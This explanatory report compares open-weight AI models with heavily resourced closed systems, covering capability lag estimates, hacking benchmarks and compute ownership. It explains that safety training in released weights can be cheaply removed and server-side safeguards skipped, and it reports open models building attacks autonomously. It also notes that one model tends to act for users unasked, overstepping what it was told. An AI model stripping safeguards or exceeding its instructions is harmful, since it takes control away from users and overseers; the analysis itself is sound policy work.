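# Open AI models and a few heavily resourced systems: how power is divided and what follows for safety

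## What are open models and heavily resourced systems?

An open-weight AI model, or open model, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Both kinds are widely used in late 2026, and the people who run them have very unequal resources. In November 2026, researchers at the American company Thinking Machines Lab took a laptop onto a plane, put it in airplane mode and had a freely downloadable model write a flight simulator. They had a playable one within a few minutes, according to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). The largest AI companies, meanwhile, run their best models from data centres that hold more than a million specialised chips.

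Anyone can repeat what the researchers did on the plane, and no outsider can switch the model off. The companies can run huge numbers of copies at once, train the next model and decide who may use it. A *heavily resourced system* is a model together with the computing fleet, money, staff and data of the company or state behind it. A *low-power open model* is an open model that runs on hardware a person or small organisation can own. "Power" here means computing resources, not political power.

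### Weights, training and running

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as the values a model learns in training and then uses to turn inputs into outputs. *Training* sets the weights. A computer gives the model text or tasks, scores the result, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this many times. *Running* the model means using the finished weights to produce an answer from input text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

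Both jobs use *compute*, or computing capacity. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Training uses compute up front, while running the model uses more with every answer, and a developer can reduce one by increasing the other. Inkling 2 Mini, the model on the plane, sends each token through its middle layers three times. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version without these loops saved the lab 7.5% of the training cost but needed 2.4 times as much compute in operation to reach the same performance.

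*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on smaller and more specialised data. It takes far less compute than the original training, as CSET points out, so a group that could not have built a model can still adapt one. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Thinking Machines Lab did this within its own family of models. It removed two-thirds of the specialised sub-networks from the model that became Inkling 2 Mini, then retrained the rest on a trillion tokens from a larger internal model.

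An *agent* is a model that someone has set up to take many steps towards a goal, with tools such as a browser or a command line. The surrounding software passes the model's instructions to the tools and returns the results, and the model picks its next step. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company's announcement of a large open model, describes a run in which the model spent 48 hours designing, optimising and checking a small computer chip without human help. The chip worked in simulation. (This is a showcase that the developer picked, so it gives no idea how often such runs fail.)

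Open-source software comes with code that anyone can read and rebuild. By contrast, many developers of open models publish the weights but withhold the training data and often some of the code, so users can run and alter the model but cannot recreate it from scratch. CSET therefore calls a model open if its weights are available, and reserves "open-source" for models that meet the established criteria for open-source software.

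### Why nobody can take back a release

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls. It can ban a user, screen requests, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these powers over every copy that others make. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". The weights are files, and a copy on someone else's disk works without contacting the developer.

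Safeguards fail after release for a related reason. Some, such as request filters and account monitoring, run on the developer's servers, so a person running a private copy can leave them out. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, but the results of that training are stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of doing so as minimal. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the damage.

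Licences do not reliably prevent misuse of open models. Meta's terms for its open models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese users put the models to military use anyway. A developer can sue a company it can identify, but it cannot see what happens on a private machine.

So the precautions that matter are mostly those a developer takes before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, before release. A skill that a model never learned is harder to bring out than one it has learned to withhold. Someone with the right data and enough compute could still train the skill in, so the measure makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

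Moonshot also waited about a week and a half before publishing the weights of both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. Until then it offered each model through its own service, so each was in practice a closed model that Moonshot could have withdrawn.

The same permanence attracts many users to open models. A hospital or ministry that builds on a closed model depends on a supplier that may raise the price, change the model or cut off access, while a downloaded copy stays as it is.

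### Five tiers of models

Whether a model fits on a given machine depends above all on memory. The weights need roughly

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

and developers now store many models at about 4 bits per parameter, or half a byte. The amount of calculation is a separate matter, because most large models are *mixtures of experts*: they consist of many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. All of the parameters have to be stored somewhere, but only the active ones do any work at a given moment.

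**Models for a laptop or a single graphics card.** Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active per token. The formula gives about 13 gigabytes, but the real figure is about 20, partly because the lab stores some layers at higher precision. Ollama's *inkling-2-mini*, a download page for people who run models at home, recommends a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory, and the laptop on the plane had 48.

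**Models for one server.** Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has a trillion parameters and takes up about 520 gigabytes when compressed. Running it requires eight H100 chips or four of the newer B200s, according to Local AI Master, a hobbyist guide. A university department or a mid-sized company can buy such a machine, but very few households would.

The boundary between these two tiers is not sharp. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a test in which the firm Axel Labs ran a model of 748 billion parameters on one consumer graphics card, using a large amount of ordinary computer memory to hold what did not fit on the card. Mixtures of experts suit this setup because most of their weights are unused at any moment. The model usually runs slower this way, since ordinary memory supplies data to the chip much more slowly than the card's own memory does.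 The delay matters little to someone who can wait overnight for an answer, but a great deal to someone who wants a hundred agents working at once.

**The largest open models.** Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the number of active parameters at 104 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that the model barely fits into one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the older B200s, but Moonshot recommends linked installations of 64 or more chips for efficient service. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same model with much more training, followed in October. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, announced an open model with 2.74 trillion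 parameters in early December, according to Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026).

Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, is a current example of a **closed public model**. To use it, a customer needs only a device with an internet connection and a way to pay. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Opus 5.5 at twice those prices. Anthropic handles the chips and does not publish how many one copy of the model runs on.

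Developers use **unreleased models** internally or with chosen partners. The larger Inkling model whose outputs went into Inkling 2 Mini was unreleased, at least in the form the lab used. An unreleased model is not necessarily stronger than the public ones, but outsiders have few ways to find out. Below, "the frontier" therefore means the highest capability of any *publicly known* model at a given date.

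A model can be open without being low-power. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but almost nobody can run it at home, and adapting it is harder still. Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, said in Lambert's *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, that just loading the weights would require a full B300 server, and he expected further training to take a lot of engineering. A claim about what "open models" give individuals may therefore be true of Inkling 2 Mini but false of Kimi K3.

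Customers can also rent open models from hosting companies, which run them on their own servers and sell access by the token, much as closed developers do. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that in July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such access, were all Chinese open models. Renters can use a large model without buying hardware, but they give up some of the privacy and control of running their own copy, because the host can see their traffic and close their account.

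On DeepSWE v1.1, a test of programming tasks, Thinking Machines Lab reports 48.2% for Inkling 2 Mini, and Moonshot cites 67.3% for Kimi K3, which has about a hundred times as many parameters. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups may differ, but programming skill clearly does not rise in proportion to size. Thinking Machines Lab also found that extra loops improved the model's reasoning but not the number of facts it could recall, which depends mostly on total parameters. Its small model makes up for this by searching the web, which it could not do in airplane mode.

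### Capability, autonomy and resources

Capability, autonomy and resources are all unequally divided, and people arguing about "powerful AI" often confuse them. *Capability* is what a model can do when someone sets it a task. *Autonomy* is how long a system works, and how wide a range of actions it takes, without a person approving its steps. It depends partly on the model's skill and partly on the permissions its operator grants, so a bank that makes staff approve every action can have a very capable model with hardly any autonomy. *Resources* are the chips, money, people and data that an actor can devote to its models.

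A company can own a model close to the best in the world and lack the chips to run as many copies as people want. Moonshot was in this position in the summer of 2026. Its own announcement ranked Kimi K3 behind only two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the podcast, however, Lambert called the company's service "totally broken" because demand exceeded supply, and Brand, who was paying for the most expensive plan, found the model useful but considerably slower than its American rivals. These are two users' impressions from the first week after launch, when any service is under strain, but they are enough to illustrate the point.

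A system can also act autonomously without many resources. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 tends towards "excessive proactiveness" and may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous. That tendency is in the weights, so anyone who runs the model gets it, including operators with one server and nobody monitoring it.

A system's resources come from its operator, not from the model. The same Kimi K3 weights are a modest research tool at a university with one server, and part of a heavily resourced system at a cloud company that runs thousands of copies. The distinction between open models and heavily resourced systems therefore depends on who runs the model at least as much as on which model it is.

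### Companies, states and mixtures of the two

Most of the systems named so far belong to companies. A company's managers decide whether to release a model, what to charge and whom to refuse, and they answer to shareholders, customers and courts. A state can control a system directly through its own laboratories and data centres. CSET lists the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, among the developers of open models. Unlike companies, states can also make laws and compel others to obey them.

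Many cases fall between the two. SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company, built A.X K2, a model with 688 billion parameters. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as part of the Korean government's programme for a "sovereign" AI model. The government set the national aim, and the developers made the design decisions, including choosing a model size to fit the compute they had.

The motives behind China's open models are harder to determine. Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba have commercial reasons to publish weights, such as attracting developers to their services. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping committed the country to openness in AI as a strategy, in a speech that Lambert describes as short on detail. Around the same time, Alibaba announced that its next large model would be open-weight, which Lambert regarded as a marked change. The company may have been following the state,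 or both may have seen the same advantage. The difference would matter if the government reversed its policy. It could stop future releases, but it could not recall weights that had already been published.

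## How far behind the strongest systems are open models?

At the beginning of December 2026, the best open model was about three months behind the best closed one on a broad index of tests. In hacking, the latest estimate, from October, was six to seven months, and models small enough for a home computer were probably most of a year behind. Each of these figures is a *capability lag*, the time since the frontier first reached the open model's current level. The estimates depend heavily on which tests and rules analysts use. For Kimi K3 alone, they range from about six weeks to more than five months.

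### Counting the months

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the model's lag as the time since the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale designed for comparing models over time. That closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days only because time had passed and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model.

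In symbols, let C(t) be the best closed score available by date t, and O(t) the best open score. Then

lag on date t = t − (the first date s on which C(s) ≥ O(t))

The lag therefore grows by one day every day and drops suddenly when a better open model appears.

Open models lag by 93 days, but they may take more or less time than that to match today's frontier. On 3 December the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points to Kimi's 337. The time until an open model scores 368 is the *forward-looking gap*, which nobody can measure until it ends. Suppose closed models are 8 points ahead and gain 2 points a month, while open models gain 1. The open models are now where the closed ones were 4 months ago (8 ÷ 2), but they will need 8 months to reach the closed models' present level (8 ÷ 1). The two figures are equal only if both groups improve at the same rate.

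The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, made both calculations in July, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The backward-looking lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 estimated the score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners, and extended the trend lines of Chinese models until they reached it. Moonshot's line reached that score about 8.6 months after the April announcement, and the line for the best Chinese models as a group reached it after 11 months. These are extrapolations from a handful of releases, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Still, the forward-looking gap, which determines how long defenders have to prepare, was roughly twice the lag.

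### Broad measures of capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes a Capabilities Index (ECI) that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it reported that open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), with an average score difference of 7 points. The gap varied widely over that period. It closed completely for a while in 2024, when Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B scored level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. The gap reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

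Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing, because the earlier figure had a wide interval and some of the method changed.

The four months also depend on a generous rule for ties. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch resampled its data many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model beat an older closed model in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch treated it as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. A rough check points the same way. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, and at that speed 8 points correspond to

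8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The "four months" figure is the time since the frontier was last statistically hard to tell apart from the best open model, so it understates the time since the frontier was actually at the same level.

Raschka's rule requires an equal or higher score, but it gives shorter lags for some models because it uses a different index. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind, or about six months, when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. That puts it about three months behind its Chinese rival.

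There is no sign in this series that the lag is steadily approaching zero. In *Prediction*, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, forecast that a frontier-level open model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### Public and private tests

The type of test affects the estimated gap more than the tie rule does. A 2026 comparison covered nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with questions that are at least partly secret. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. From about 110 such intervals, they concluded that open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the partly or fully secret ones. In both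 groups, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and had grown since.

Developers collect much of their training data from the web, so a model may have been trained on the answers to public test questions. Developers can also tune a model for the kind of question that a well-known benchmark contains. Epoch finds it plausible that the makers of open models do this more aggressively than the makers of closed ones, which would explain why open models do worse on private tests.

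Some of the difference may be an artefact, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through other hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, which may have made closed models look better than they were. Both problems inflate the gap on private tests, so eight to ten months could be too high. The researchers nevertheless suspected, without having measured it, that the gap in ordinary work was even larger, since the big closed developers have more varied data and more business customers to learn from.

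For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that the set-up worked. CAISI tested the three closed models without their outer layer of safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. The scores below are percentages.

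| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
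| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser component) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score close to the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, so the gap doesn't show in those rows. On PortBench, the only test in the table that CAISI keeps secret, GLM-5.2 scores about half as high as the two best closed models. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would have meant a lag of at most two months, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, a model from February.

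To combine such different tests, CAISI borrowed a method from the marking of school exams called item response theory. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, in this case from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. If a task is far too easy for two models, p is close to 1 for both and their scores reveal little about which is better. The harder tests therefore do most of the work in separating strong models. On this scale GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes it six months behind at release. For hacking alone its equal was Opus 4.6, a little over four months older.

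### Hacking skills and long tasks

The most detailed study of the lag in a single field comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on two kinds of work.

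One part consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need:

- 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security;
- 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field;
- 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years;
- 8 suit an expert with more than ten.

Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

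The other part was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. The testers ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it was released.

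AISI's overall figure of four to seven months comes from these results. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months, so the gap in hacking had apparently narrowed. The 17-benchmark comparison shows the opposite trend, and the disagreement is hard to resolve because the two projects use different tests and counting rules.

AISI puts less weight on the network result than on the narrow tasks because it has only a few such simulations. It also cannot tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of the task after so much work. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that reaches step 11 there might not get as far inside a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of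 the open models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its costs may have differed. For the price of one attempt on the network with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help if success is partly luck, but much less if the model gets stuck at the same step each time.

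Letting a model use more tokens per attempt can also make a large difference. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes work by Lyptus Research, which measures hacking skill by how long a task would take a human. The best models of early 2026 managed tasks of about three hours, and that length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed by 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long. But when the researchers let GPT-5.3-Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, its limit rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, an improvement that would take about ten months at the usual pace. The GPT-5.3-Codex figures can't settle whether open models would benefit in the same way, but if they do, a patient operator could make up for the whole lag by paying for more tokens.

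AISI warned that its July figure might not last. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, and the open models it tested had only reached the level of the strongest systems from February. Kimi K3 made up part of the difference, scoring 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's testing, well above GLM-5.2 but below the 57% that Mythos Preview had achieved.

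Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the strongest open model for hacking by the autumn. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete, sophisticated attacks without human help. A little over five months earlier, Anthropic, where they work, had described Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this. Analysts can rarely measure a forward-looking gap, but they can measure this one because it has already closed. However, Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and two models can have the same kind of ability without being equally good at it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, Barry compared the scores of many models on Epoch's hacking index and placed GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had been six to seven months before.

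Larger gaps also appear outside hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Open models were about seven months behind on that test.

### Models that fit on home hardware

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models that can run on one top-of-the-range gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

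Scores that Epoch published in May 2026 allow a newer estimate. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released on 25 February 2026, scored 144.9 on the Capabilities Index. It has 35 billion parameters, which take up about 17.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The first closed model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, with 147.3. The lag at release was therefore a little over ten months, within the range that Epoch had found the year before. This estimate rests on one model and has a wide margin of error. Epoch also tested the version that Alibaba runs on its own servers, and a compressed copy at home may do slightly worse. Other small models might do better, but one candidate, Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April, did not yet have a score.

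In the same data, the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4 points and the best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. A person with a gaming card was almost as far behind the best open model as that model was behind GPT-5.5 Pro. The gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Flash was 14.5 points, or about a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

### Launch days, choice of index and unreleased models

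Estimates of Kimi K3's lag from the same two weeks show how much the answer depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaling01 estimated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months when Moonshot announced the model. On the related Progress Index, Raschka estimated 95 days, counting from the release of the weights eleven days after the announcement. On Epoch's index, scaling01 estimated 4.4 to 5.3 months.

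According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is particularly good at them. Epoch's index also gives weight to difficult mathematics, where early results put Kimi K3 behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. A company that wants an assistant for everyday programming may reasonably care more about the shorter lag on the Intelligence Index. Epoch's index is the better guide to general capability because it accounts for how hard each test is. The choice of index also affects forecasts. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never did on Epoch's.

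The measured gap also depends on timing, because people tend to ask about it just after a big open release, when it is smallest. On 23 October 2026, the day Kimi K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's service, Willison noted that it had 55 points on the Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead, with 58, and three other leading closed models had 53. Six weeks later, Kimi K3.1 Pro looked much further from the frontier on Raschka's index. Fitting smooth trend lines through many releases and measuring the distance between them reduces the effect of timing. For Kimi K3, this raised scaling01's estimate of the gap to 6.1 months on Epoch's index and 2.9 months on the Intelligence Index. However, a trend line would be slow to reflect a real breakthrough by an open developer.

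None of these methods can count a model that outsiders don't know about, and they differ on models that the public knows about but cannot use. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview, possibly not the final one, from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates as nearly equal to it, went on general sale on 9 June. Raschka counts only publicly available models, which means measuring open models' lag at this level of ability from June. An analyst who counts announcements would measure it from two months earlier, and one who could see inside the company would measure it from up to three and a half months earlier.

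## Who controls the computing power, and what does it buy?

A three-month lag between open and leading models describes the difference between one copy of each. The total work a model does also depends on how many chips its operator has, and differences in chips are far larger than a few months of progress. Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. A slightly different handful of companies use them to build the leading models, and developers of open models spend a small fraction of what these companies do.

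### Owning chips and using them

The owner of a chip and its user are often different companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The tracking misses some owners, so the true share may differ. Epoch AI credits every rented chip to the company that rents it out, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the ownership figures, although they are two of the world's biggest users.

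Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Its total compute commitments came to $895.4 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), so it may not remain purely a tenant.

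Companies that rent chips pay extra when they need more quickly. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices in the third quarter of 2026, and its ratio of revenue to compute and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72. Rijo blames the same purchase for the company's swing from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million. But Anthropic also booked a roughly $2 billion charge for matching donations that quarter, which is more than the loss, so the fall in the ratio is a better guide to what the rented chips cost.

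Some AI developers rent computing power from their competitors. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models through its xAI division, agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, as Epoch AI pointed out in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google also rents chips to Anthropic while developing its own Gemini models. The owner of rented chips doesn't control what runs on them from day to day, but it can decide not to renew the lease. Anthropic rents from at least four companies, which must reduce the power any one of them has over it.

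For the users, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, covering research, training and running models:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
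| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips resembled what Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, Epoch also estimated the number from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, and got 1.64 million chips.

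Anthropic's figure is less certain because it relies heavily on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity. The computing power available to Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab is hard to estimate because the parent companies don't say how they split their chips between the lab, advertising systems and (in Google's case) cloud customers. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its lab may have had less computing power than OpenAI did.

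All of these numbers are a year old, and the computing fleets have grown since then. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025.

### Why the leading labs use a minority, and for how long

The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for the five labs. Chipmakers had sold around 20 million by the end of 2025, but new chips take weeks or months to install. If the delay is one quarter, Epoch estimates that 16 million were running, and the five labs used about 38% of them. If it is two quarters, 12 million were running and the labs' share was roughly half. Epoch thinks the five labs probably had less than half.

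Much of the remaining computing power is not used for frontier language models. Meta and Google use large numbers of chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show, which is very profitable. Smaller developers, companies that host open models, and people working on images, biology or robotics use some of the rest.

The labs' share has been rising, though. If a group of labs expands its compute by a factor g each year while the world's stock expands by a factor w, then after t years

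share = starting share × (g ÷ w)^t

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's total stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of that stock between them and these growth rates continue. Their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. Epoch AI has since found that quarterly sales of new computing capacity grow by about 2.5 times a year. If the total stock grew at that slower rate, the two companies would pass 80% in three years.

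This formula can't serve as a forecast once the share nears 100%, because the labs can then grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Epoch calculates that to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, starting from around $1 trillion, which it could afford only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy. Otherwise, the labs' growth will slow within a few years.

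People who run open models on rented servers would face higher prices before then. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip had already risen by about 30% that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes.

### What the developers of open models have

Epoch AI calculated in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), two Chinese developers of open models, combined. The two Chinese companies published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026, but the accounts cover different parts of 2025. The table below gives Epoch AI's underlying figures in millions of dollars, with each total scaled to twelve months in the last column.

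| Developer | Period | Research and training | Running models | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | all of 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 6,800 |
| MiniMax | January–September | 142 | 38 | 240 |
| Z.ai | January–June | 183 | 9 | 384 |

On this basis, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as the two Chinese companies combined. The true ratio may be a little lower, since the scaling assumes steady spending and both Chinese companies were growing. Anthropic's numbers come from press reports, not audited accounts. Anthropic spent about 7 times as much as the other two together on research and training, but almost 40 times as much on running models.

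Openness explains part of that second ratio. Other companies host open models, and Z.ai has helped some customers install its models on their own premises, as ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* describes. The cost of running those models appears in the accounts of the hosts and customers, not the developer. Still, a developer that earns little from running its models has little to spend on the next one. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

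China as a whole is short of chips. Epoch estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. It also estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (between 290,000 and 1.6 million) had been smuggled past American export controls by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. That implies a total of around 2 million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

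Chinese companies can use more computing power than this because they also rent chips abroad. MiniMax owns no training clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on Chinese systems as lower bounds because China discloses so little.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far, so there are no figures for individual Chinese labs comparable to those for the five American ones. Epoch AI's ownership data also has no separate entry for universities or governments. American national laboratories fall under "Other", and the entry for China covers Chinese companies, not the Chinese state. Projects that governments outside the United States promote as "sovereign AI" made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of those chips too.

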